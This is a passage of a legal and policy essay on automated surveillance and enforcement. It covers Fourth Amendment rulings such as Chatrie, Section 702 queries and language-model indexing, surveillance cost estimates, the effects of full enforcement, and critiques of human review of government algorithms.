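Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer searches, takes a position between Litt's and Cohn's. In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), he argues that the size of a search depends on what it exposes to human observation, and mainly on how the filter is set. The amount of data that passes through the filter doesn't matter much, and neither does the number of results by itself, because an empty result can reveal a lot. If an officer asks a telephone company which of its customers called a suicide helpline last month and the answer is nobody, the officer has learned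 something about every customer.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a case in which the size of a search depends on how it is measured. In 2025, federal investigators had only an online username for a suspect in a child exploitation case. The suspect had told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and prosecutors obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user. The search is tiny by Kerr's measure, since hardly anyone else will have asked that question, but it could be one of the largest in history if measured by the number of private conversations a computer might have to check.

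Kerr's approach keeps more protection than Litt's, because exposing even a little protected information normally requires a warrant. But it doesn't address Cohn's point about people who censor themselves. It also depends on the government using only the filters it has disclosed.

### What the Supreme Court settled in Chatrie

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court had a chance to choose between these views. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019 and escaped with $195,000. Security cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find every phone in a certain area at a certain time. Google had to search Location History, a service that more than 500 million people had switched on and that recorded where their phones were about every two minutes.

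Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine and received two hours of their movements, including places outside that radius. They then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

On 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them that people can reasonably expect their phone's location to stay private, even when the police want only two hours of records and a company holds them. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the records as Chatrie's property.

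The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie had argued that it was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to ban, because Google had to scan all its users to find 19. A federal appeals court accepted that argument in another case in 2024. In a brief, Kerr (2026) urged the justices to reject it. Only Gorsuch wrote that the government was already searching when it made Google go through the data.

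Under *Chatrie*, police conduct a search when they acquire location records, but the status of the scan before that remains open. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that a ruling against the scan would also threaten warrants for everyone who searched for a particular phrase, and that the Court didn't decide whether the government may buy similar data instead. One passage of Kagan's opinion is in tension with any test based on output. She wrote that taking only a few hours from a record of everyone's movements hardly reduces the intrusion, because officials can choose whichever hours they like.

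The details of the case make automated screening look less protective than the idea of a filter suggests. According to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion, the police first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The warrant did not require them to narrow it. Geofencing also seems to have been a poor way to find suspects. Kerr quotes Richard Salgado, who helped create Google's policy on these warrants, as calling them little more than "investigative lottery tickets". In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' own phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. That change probably protects its users more than the judgment does.

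### Section 702 and the analyst's query

The NSA's scanning raises the same question on a larger scale. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so the agencies also collect Americans' messages.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes the safeguards. Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the agencies' rules on how they choose targets, when they must delete or mask details about Americans, and how analysts may search the stored messages. The court does not approve each target. Before running a query, an analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose, search terms that are not too broad, and a written reason based on facts.

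The safeguards apply to the query because that is usually when an official turns from a foreign target to a particular American. The agencies obtained the American's messages lawfully while watching somebody else, and the messages may sit unread among millions of others until someone searches for them. The surveillance court holds that these rules together make queries about Americans reasonable without a warrant. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal appeals court in New York disagreed with that reasoning and held that each such query needs its own justification under the Fourth Amendment. The trial judge in that case later ruled that the government should have had a warrant.

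### When a language model reads the messages

A traditional search engine keeps an index of the documents in which each word appears. A language model can turn each document into a long series of numbers representing its meaning. An analyst searching for attempts to buy a centrifuge could then find a message that contains neither "buy" nor "centrifuge". To build such an index, the software has to process every message in advance, including those of Americans nobody has asked about.

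The Texas note argues that this is probably how recently approved NSA and CIA tools work, although the agencies have blacked out most of the official descriptions. In 2023, the NSA excluded "processing" from its definition of a query. Processing includes anything a machine does on its own to identify, label or organise messages. It no longer counts as processing if the system shows information to a person, or uses the information for an investigation without involving a person.

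The surveillance court approved the change, reasoning that privacy is at stake when someone inspects or uses a message, and that data a machine has only prepared for searching has no effect until then. In 2024 it approved a CIA system that processes messages as they arrive and returns results only when an analyst includes the system in a query. The court didn't fully adopt Posner's view, because software that picks out a person and acts on what it finds is subject to the same rules as an analyst. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes a test of human observability, under which automated systems would face closer legal scrutiny if they made private information visible to people without anyone asking, but not for steps that only prepare for an analyst's search.

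This distinction is reasonable for an index of words but harder to defend for labels. A model that marks a message as "possible fraud" or "sympathetic to the target" has already done some of the analyst's work, without a reason specific to the person who wrote the message. The written justification comes later and covers only the analyst's search. An analyst who searches by meaning may also retrieve Americans' messages without typing any American's name, so the search might not count as a query about an American.

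The note gives a legal reason for keeping a person at the start of the process. A query needs a factual justification before anyone looks, and it would be hard for a model to produce one without first reading the protected messages. This requirement ensures that an analyst begins the search, but the analyst may still not know why the model ranked one message above another.

### How often the FBI searches for Americans

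According to the intelligence agencies' annual transparency reports, the FBI made roughly 3 million queries about Americans in the year to November 2021. The number fell to about 119,000 the following year, 57,000 the year after that and 5,518 in the year to November 2024. The first figure is unusually high because about 1.9 million queries came from one investigation into foreign hackers, in which the FBI was checking for possible victims.

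Much of the later fall followed changes to software and procedure. The FBI's systems used to include Section 702 data in searches by default, but staff now have to choose to include it. Lawyers also have to approve large batches of queries. This supports Garfinkel's argument that one change to a program can alter the behaviour of thousands of officials. The logs also helped, because Justice Department reviewers used them to find improper searches for people arrested at protests in 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

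But the counts depend on what the system records as a query. In October 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that one FBI tool had let staff filter messages by participant without logging a query, so the recent figures may be too low. A model that labels every message in advance would also not add to the count.

### The case for Section 702 and its renewal

Defenders of the programme have several good arguments. It targets foreigners abroad, and four appeals courts have found it reasonable for the agencies to collect Americans' messages incidentally. The Texas note credits it with helping to stop terrorist plots, catch spies and document atrocities in Ukraine. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. That is evidence that officials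 use the material heavily, but it does not show how much they would lose without it.

They also have a practical objection to requiring warrants. An agent investigating whether foreign hackers have attacked an American company has no probable cause to suspect the company of anything, and so might not get a warrant to look for evidence that would help the company. Supporters of a warrant rule reply that Congress could make exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent. A warrant amendment failed in the House of Representatives in April 2024 on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

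Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, after members of both parties helped defeat a short extension, as the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported. Surveillance continued because the surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March, and the law allows collection until that approval runs out. A month later, lawmakers were in no hurry to act, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

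In November, the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, lawmakers had not settled whether to attach renewal to the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two senior Democrats on intelligence matters, were pushing for renewal before the new Congress sits. Privacy groups object to that timing and want a warrant rule.

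### Which examples resemble the dog

The search across three lists comes closest to Garfinkel's ideal. Each run is limited to one question, and it reliably finds the repeated number, although that number could belong to a courier rather than a robber. But the search is less visible than a dog, and Ana and Dev would never learn that the police had searched lists with their names on them. They would depend on a judge and the phone companies to object for them.

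Geofence warrants do worse. If Salgado is right, they seldom identified anyone. The warrant in *Chatrie* fixed the place and time of the first search but let the police decide whom to follow after that. Google could see what the police were requesting and made them ask for less, but its users could not see the requests. Traffic cameras look better in principle because their purpose is narrow. Both they and the risk scores used in courts have been in use long enough to show whether such promises are kept.

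Section 702 has a broad stated purpose, foreign intelligence. Judges see the procedures, and reviewers can check analysts' queries. The people whose messages a model has processed can see none of this, and the public does not know the model's error rate. The model's purpose is also less fixed than a dog's. Retraining an explosives dog to find political pamphlets would take months and its handlers would notice, whereas an analyst can run a new query on the same index in seconds.

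## The view that cheap enforcement becomes mass enforcement

An analyst who can run a query in seconds can run thousands in a week. Some critics think this matters more than whether a person or a machine reads the results. They argue that most people have escaped the state's attention more because watching them cost too much than because officials used good judgement. If they are right, a cheap system could do more harm than an expensive one, even if the cheap one makes fewer mistakes and nobody misuses it.

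### The price of following a car

The idea has some support on the US Supreme Court. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices called this a search, but the majority relied on the narrow ground that the police had trespassed on the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and three others, relied instead on the length of the tracking. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so the police would have done it only for an unusually important case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with him about long-term tracking. She added that limited resources and community hostility ordinarily check police abuse,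 but don't restrain surveillance that is cheap and secret.

Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) supplied some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They priced an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour and assumed that following a driver covertly takes five cars, so that one is ready whichever way the driver turns.

| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
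|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location bought from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

A beeper sends a radio signal that two agents have to follow by car, day and night. With GPS, two agents spend an hour fitting the tracker and an hour removing it, and the police pay a monthly fee of about $40. Four weeks of tracking by car cost 770 times as much as by GPS. The estimates leave out equipment, and the phone company's price dates from 2009, but better figures would hardly change the comparison.

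Bankston and Soltani draw on law professor Harry Surden's argument that high costs work like unwritten rights, and that lawmakers should replace these with written rights when technology removes the costs. They propose a rule of thumb for courts that police invade a reasonable expectation of privacy when they use a new technique that costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less. The rule fits the Supreme Court's decisions fairly well. In 1983 the Court let police use a beeper to follow a car on public roads. Tracking with a beeper costs a bit under half as much as using five cars, while GPS costs far less than a tenth as much as a beeper.

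They admit that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A bigger problem is that the rule compares each technique only with the generation before it. Three new technologies in a row, each costing a third as much as the last, would together cut the cost by 96% without breaking the rule.

### Listening without listeners

Bankston and Soltani estimated the cost of collecting information but not of interpreting it. In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they meet, from spying, which records what they say. Phones and credit cards made surveillance cheap years ago, but spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the recordings. Schneier thinks this work has been the main limit on spying.

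The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shows how much labor mass surveillance took. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and around 180,000 informers, or roughly one person for every 60 inhabitants, and it still couldn't listen to everyone.

A language model can do much of this listening. It can summarise an hour's conversation on one page and sort millions of conversations by topic. Officials could then ask who has discussed a subject in the past month, who passes on instructions to whom, or who plans to attend a protest. They could also ask about saved conversations from before they suspected anybody. Schneier accepts that the models miss things and make mistakes, but human listeners do too, and a model, unlike a person, can be copied a million times.

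His claim that governments will use AI this way is a prediction, based mainly on how little they have done to limit mass surveillance. The Stasi also showed that a determined state will pay for the labour. High costs probably protect people best when the government is only mildly interested in them, as it is in nearly everyone in most democracies.

### Records the government can buy

American agencies already hold far more information than their staff could read, and they bought much of it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. *Chatrie* extended the protection to shorter periods. The agencies argue that these rulings cover only records they compel a company to produce, so they buy similar records from data brokers without a warrant.

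Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) summarizes findings by the press and members of Congress on the military's purchases of commercial data. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly pay for a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

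Before language models, analysts had to sort such material into categories, such as names and telephone numbers, and software then linked files that shared an entry. Suppose an agency holds posts from an anonymous forum and a file of phone locations without names. Older software would find nothing to link. A language model could work out from the posts that the writer works nights as a nurse at a particular hospital and has a child at a particular school. An analyst could then look for a phone that travels between the two. Researchers have already used language models to match pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and to identify people in anonymized interviews.

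The analyst can also start with a characteristic instead of a person and ask who in the data is likely to join a protest against immigration raids or organise one against abortion. Some of the answers will be wrong. Just Security points out that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one.

Defenders of the purchases can say it would be odd to bar only the government from buying records that advertisers buy, though an advertiser can't put anyone on a watchlist or send an officer to their door. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to ban many of these purchases, but the Senate never took it up. Support for a ban crosses party lines, and the libertarian Cato Institute argues that AI has made it more urgent to close the loophole.

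Some of the limits are in contracts. Purchased data was one of Anthropic's concerns in its dispute with the Department of War. OpenAI's agreement with the Department, as amended in March 2026, prohibits "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans and "deliberate" tracking of them, including with commercial data. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* warns that these two qualifiers could remove much of the protection. An analyst who searches a huge file for a foreign suspect and finds thousands of Americans may not have deliberately tracked any of them.

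### Two million cases for the price of 20,000

The worry about cost also applies to accurate systems. In an invented example, an agency has a budget of 8 million to investigate and penalise people. Each case costs 400 in staff time, and 10% of the penalties fall on people who did nothing wrong. The agency then buys software that cuts the cost of a case to 4 and the error rate to 3%.

| | Before | After, spending the whole budget | After, with the same number of cases |
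|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per case | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| Cases | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Wrongful penalties | 2,000 | 60,000 | 600 |
| Total spending | 8 million | 8 million | 80,000 |

The number of wrongful penalties is the budget divided by the cost per case, multiplied by the error rate. It rises whenever the cost per case falls by a larger factor than the error rate. In this example, cases become 100 times cheaper but errors only about three times rarer, so an agency that spends its whole budget penalizes 30 times as many people wrongly. To keep wrongful penalties at 2,000, the agency would need an error rate of 0.1%.

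The software's effect depends on what the agency does with the savings. If the agency handles the same 20,000 cases, the software is better for everybody. But handling about 67,000 cases would use just over 3% of the old budget and bring wrongful penalties back up to 2,000.

Some agencies do expand enforcement when it becomes cheaper. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the pursuit of welfare debts, greatly increased the number of cases. Albany, New York, issued 12,000 speeding tickets in ten days with only eight of its 20 planned cameras running, according to The Drive. Fines can also fund more enforcement. If each case costs 4, one fine of 50 pays for the next 12 cases. Hartzog and colleagues note that Philadelphia took in $17 million from red-light cameras in 2013. An agency has less reason to expand enforcement if it can't keep the fines or if the finance ministry takes back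 the savings.

The example also assumes that there are two million people worth pursuing and that the error rate stays at 3% as the agency works down from its strongest cases to its weakest. The error rate would probably rise, because fewer of the people further down the list will have done anything wrong. But full enforcement might also deter people, leaving fewer offences to pursue.

An agency chief could fairly reply that the software also raises the number of correct penalties from 18,000 to 1.94 million. If the offence is tax evasion, the extra revenue could pay for many hospitals, and anyone who receives a penalty is less likely than before to be innocent. The value of this trade-off depends largely on how easily the 60,000 people wrongly penalised can get their money back. If they all appealed and each hearing cost 400 in staff time, the total would be 24 million, three times the agency's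 budget. An agency that automates penalties but not appeals may therefore find it cheapest to make appealing difficult.

### Whether to punish every offence

Even if an automated system made no mistakes, a state would still have to decide how much of its law it should enforce. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have warned that where most drivers ignore a speed limit, trying to enforce it will overwhelm police, prosecutors and courts. Cameras remove much of this constraint on enforcement. In 2018, an Italian town logged 58,568 speeding violations in two weeks. If legislators set a fine expecting police to overlook most offences, it may be reasonable for a driver who is fined once every few years but ruinous for one who is fined every day.

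It isn't obvious what full enforcement of a speed limit would mean. The figure of more than 500 tickets for an hour's commute comes from an experiment that Hartzog and three colleagues presented in 2013. They gave 52 programmers the speed limits and a car's recorded speeds for the journey, and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

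Suppose a car does 68 miles an hour in a 65 zone for ten minutes, and a sensor takes a reading every second. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets. A program that treats the ten minutes as a single offence issues one ticket, and a program that allows drivers an extra five miles an hour issues none. All three programmers could say they had followed their instructions.

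Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programmers had to choose between the letter of the law and its intent. The researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself. Lawyers might do better, but probably not enough to remove the problem. Escher's *Cod(e)ifying The Law* reports early results from a later experiment in which both legal experts and programmers varied considerably in how they encoded a statute.

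Somebody therefore decides how lenient an automated system will be. While a police officer makes that choice for one car at a time, a programmer can make it for every car in a state, perhaps without noticing that it is a choice.

Legislators can also limit how much automated enforcement takes place. When New York State allowed speed cameras in New York City, it restricted them to school hours and to drivers at least 10 miles an hour over the speed limit. It set the fine at $50 with no licence points, however fast the driver was going. Streetsblog NYC's *NYC Speed Cams Only Nabbing a Fraction of Speeders* (2014) criticised the first cameras for ticketing only 900 drivers in 15 days. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, found that such laws vary greatly between states and seem to have large effects on how camera programs run. But since 2020, some cars in New York have each collected more than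 100 camera violations in a year, so the lenient fine evidently does little to stop the worst drivers.

### Breaking the law before it changes

Some people think a society needs a certain amount of undetected lawbreaking. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney, gives same-sex relationships and marijuana as examples. Both were once illegal, and many people thought they were wrong. Those people came to accept them while they were still banned, and the law changed later. People could change their minds partly because others had been breaking the law for years and had shown that it did little harm. If AI surveillance had caught or deterred those lawbreakers, the change might never have happened.

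Hartzog and colleagues make a similar argument, but Martin Luther King and Gandhi, whom they cite as examples, fit it less well. Both men broke laws openly and went to jail for it, partly to show that the laws were unjust, and better cameras would not have stopped them. Weak enforcement mainly protects people who need to hide. It protected gay couples in the 1950s, but it also protects drunk drivers and men who beat their wives, so the argument is much stronger for some laws than for others.

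Supporters of full enforcement answer that the present system is lenient only to some people. Hartzog and colleagues concede much of this. They cite Joh's earlier work on American police who use a minor traffic offence as a pretext to stop someone and look for evidence of other crimes. Officers who do this thousands of times to drivers of one race can alienate a whole community. A camera that sends every speeding driver the same fine would make many of those stops unnecessary.

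Supporters also expect bad laws to disappear faster once everyone feels their effects. In his 1869 inaugural address, President Ulysses Grant said he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. A legislature can also keep the law and lower the penalty. If police catch one speeding driver in a hundred, a $200 fine costs a habitual speeder an average of $2 per offence. Cameras that catch everyone could deter speeding about as well with a $2 fine, at least among drivers who respond to the average cost.

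Voters don't always respond as Grant hoped. In 2015, 59% of voters in Arlington, Texas, supported a ban on red-light cameras. The ban ended camera enforcement but left the law against running red lights unchanged.

Repeal also depends on who breaks the law. Most drivers speed, so a legislature that fined them all would soon face widespread complaints. Gay men, by contrast, were a small and unpopular minority when the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's ban on sodomy in 1986. About half the states had similar laws, which police seldom enforced. Full enforcement would probably have sent many people to prison before it persuaded other voters to change the law. This seems to me the weakest point in the case for full enforcement, because the people who most need a law repealed often have the fewest votes.

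Better detection may not lead to even-handed enforcement. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, argues that pervasive monitoring could give police grounds to arrest almost anyone for minor offenses such as speeding or jaywalking. American law would let them search the person arrested and often the car. Officials could then pursue only their political opponents, and each arrest would look lawful. Tokson proposes letting police search camera footage only after someone reports a crime, perhaps only a serious one, and barring the software from generating crime reports itself.

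Other proposals would replace the limit once set by staff shortages with a legal one. In *Search and Seizure Budgets*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023) suggest capping the number of searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. If the agency with the budget of 8 million were capped at 20,000 cases, wrongful penalties would stay at 600, however cheap the software became.

Hartzog and colleagues argue that governments that automate one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep another slow. Iowa City drafted an ordinance under which a camera could help with a traffic ticket only if an officer at the scene saw the offence and issued the ticket in person, which gives up most of what a camera saves. The choice of stage also matters, because a delay before the penalty protects the driver, while a delay in the appeal mostly hurts people who were wrongly penalised. A cap avoids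 both problems, but officials would still choose which 20,000 people to pursue, so it would need a rule, such as taking the most serious cases first or drawing lots.

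## The view that human review legitimises bad systems

Few governments have capped the number of people they may pursue based on software results, and most instead promise that a person will check those results. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this promise can make matters worse because it reassures the public without reliably protecting anyone.

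### What the policies ask of reviewers

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that say what people should do when governments use algorithms. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions, and 12 of those explicitly let the people affected request human review. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion. They include documents on COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, and on a tool that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the word, but they suggest that reviewers need to have the authority to disagree, understand how the system works and weigh other evidence.

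Green thinks people can't reliably provide the oversight expected of them. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each decision without examining it, and a right to later review helps only people who know about it, and only after the harm has begun. Officials with full discretion override algorithms, but the experiments he cites suggest that they often override recommendations they should have followed. Explaining how a system works can make people trust its mistakes more.

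He adds an argument from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". An agency usually buys software because it predicts better than the staff do. It then asks the same staff to spot the bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction themselves. The argument is persuasive for scores that forecast behaviour, but less so where people are better at the task, as in Victoria, where reviewers can tell a wallet from a phone when the software can't.

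### How a promise of review excuses a flawed tool

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that COMPAS risk scores might be inaccurate or biased, and that using them might deny a defendant an individualised sentence. It still allowed judges to use the scores, because judges could exercise discretion, and required that the scores come with a list of warnings. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

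Green considers this a contradiction. If the score may not change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court should have decided whether it was good enough. The court could answer that a score, like many other pieces of evidence, can make the difference in a close case without determining the outcome on its own. But the warnings it ordered included one that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. Because sentencing judges kept their discretion, the court could approve the tool without settling whether it worked for that population.

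Agencies use the same reasoning. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. The law can also encourage token human review. According to *Humanwashing*, the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave developers a reason to claim that one did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

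### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't prevent a failure may still be held responsible for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known about problems with a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

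Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the backup driver, who had been looking down, might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

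People don't always blame the operator. Elish also describes the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its screen had displayed that no dose had been delivered, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. People seem to blame operators most readily after a sudden, public accident that the operator appears to have been able to prevent.

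These cases concern public perceptions of accidents, but Green gives an example from state enforcement. Police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a face recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, so they had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. But the officers hadn't chosen to adopt such an unreliable system.

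Australia's Robodebt scheme largely removed caseworkers from calculating debts. With few front-line staff to blame, a royal commission in 2023 directed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials. This fits Green's argument, although a royal commission also has powers that a newspaper or a police chief's press office lacks.

### Officials who only seem to decide

In the cases above, the operator had some influence. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) considers people who appear to have influence but have none. Its example is a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who tells a driver that an insurance card must be on paper, with no exceptions. The driver pleads with the clerk, because people can usually be persuaded, but the clerk has no power to change the result.

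They call this "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a design feature that has outlived its function, such as the shutter click a phone plays when it takes a picture. The clerk is likewise largely decorative in an automatic process. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the image of "a human fig-leaf for automated decisions".

Dealing with a person can have value even when that person can't change the outcome. Many people would rather hear a fatal prognosis from a doctor in the room than from a screen. But the patient knows that the doctor can't change the prognosis, whereas the driver wastes an appeal on someone who can't grant it. The public also loses a chance to object, because voters who believe that officials are deciding have no reason to ask whether they want a machine to do it.

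People can also make the opposite mistake. Someone whose post is removed from a social network may blame an algorithm when a badly trained moderator removed it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that more automation might then be the remedy, though the person harmed will probably demand less of it.

### Asking whether to use the tool at all

Green wants governments to move from human oversight of each decision to institutional oversight of the tool. An agency would first have to justify its plan in writing. The law would ban some uses however accurate the tool, such as police face recognition and predictive policing, which Green suggests as candidates. For any other use, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. To count as trustworthy, a tool must have passed rigorous tests on the specific task, and outsiders must be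 able to examine its code and data.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mostly or only people | Only people |
| More trustworthy tool | Mostly or only the tool | Mostly or only people |

Green proposes that where people "mostly" make the decisions, the agency may give them the tool only if research shows that it improves those decisions. If the agency wants people to check the tool, it must assume that their review doesn't work until it has evidence that it does. Green suggests running a quick laboratory test with members of the public, then testing the staff who would do the job, and continuing to track overrides after the launch.

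The agency would then publish its report and could not use the tool until the public or an elected body approved. Since 2018, departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes a version of notice-and-comment, in which an American agency publishes a draft rule and responds to the public's comments. This is a weaker check than a council vote because the agency that wrote the rule also decides whether to adopt it. However, a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored serious objections.

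### Whether weak review is worse than none

Green's argument implies that weak human review can do more harm than good, though he doesn't want governments to drop review and let the software act alone. In an invented example, a system would wrongly penalise 1,000 people a year, and reviewers would catch 30% of these mistakes. If the agency is going to use the system whatever happens, the reviewers spare 300 people. But if there is a 50% chance that lawmakers would have rejected the system had nobody promised a review, the expected number of wrongful penalties is 700 with the promise and 500 without it.

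The promise of human review therefore increases wrongful penalties when the chance that it got the system approved is greater than the share of mistakes the reviewers catch. This comparison leaves out the value of the system's correct decisions. It also assumes that nobody is wrongly penalised if lawmakers reject the system, although officials working without software make mistakes too.

How much the promise of human review helps a system get adopted varies a great deal, as does the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. The promise was clearly important in *Loomis*, and it is decisive wherever the law forbids an agency to use a tool without a reviewer. Detroit's police adopted face recognition although many residents opposed it, so they might have adopted it without promising review. Victoria's reviewers discard nearly everything the software flags, and removing them would do drivers serious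 harm. Green himself cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the tool's errors. His argument is strongest for scores like COMPAS, where a judge cannot easily tell that a score is wrong and the judge's presence helped to get the tool approved.

### Whether institutions would do better

Institutions have more time than reviewers. Victoria's reviewers must judge thousands of pictures each day, while an auditor can spend months examining the whole programme.

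However, a written justification is only as good as the evidence in it. The journalist Adam Green reports in *Protecting the public from ‘lawless AI’* that Essex Police in England assessed the fairness of its face recognition using false-positive results from a different system. Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, calls it "rule of law gaslighting" when agencies claim to follow safeguards they essentially ignore. She wants responsible testing in real conditions before wide use, and thinks campaigners have paid too much attention to paperwork. A privacy group exposed the problem in Essex, which is a good reason to let outsiders read these assessments.

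Even an honest agency may struggle to prove that its reviewers are effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that the legal criteria are hard to make measurable and that standard tests may miss much of what happens in a real workplace.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, 2026) compared the bodies that oversee intelligence or defence in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that those with the strongest legal access to information were the most clearly barred from reviewing operations. The public also cannot easily approve a system it may not know about. Institutional oversight may therefore be weakest for the most intrusive surveillance.

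An agency determined to expand may also ignore its limits. New Orleans allowed its police to use face recognition only to identify suspects in certain serious crimes, and required reports to the city council. In 2025, the *Washington Post* revealed that officers had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years and had left the resulting arrests out of those reports. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the article appeared. The rule didn't prevent the expansion, but it made clear that the police had broken it, which would have been much harder to show if the only safeguard had been an officer's judgement.

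A vote also won't stop an agency if most voters want what it wants. Green gives no figures on how often councils refuse approval, and his objection that human reviewers legitimise bad systems applies to councils too, since their approval makes a bad system look more legitimate than any reviewer's could. But councillors have to face election, and the bans he proposes would stop them from approving some uses. Sales (2025), a judge on the UK Supreme Court, argues that no single mechanism is enough, and expects courts to fill some of the gaps where there is no comprehensive law on AI.

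### Considering the particular case

Most of the evidence against human reviewers concerns whether they improve a tool's predictions. But people may also want a human decision so that someone considers their own circumstances, and an official needn't predict better than the tool to do that.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) traces the idea of justice in the particular case, which German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, to Aristotle. He thought that like cases should be treated alike, but that general rules can't cover all human behaviour. A predictive model can't provide this kind of justice, because it treats people according to how earlier people with similar data turned out, and gives the same answer to everyone whose data are the same.

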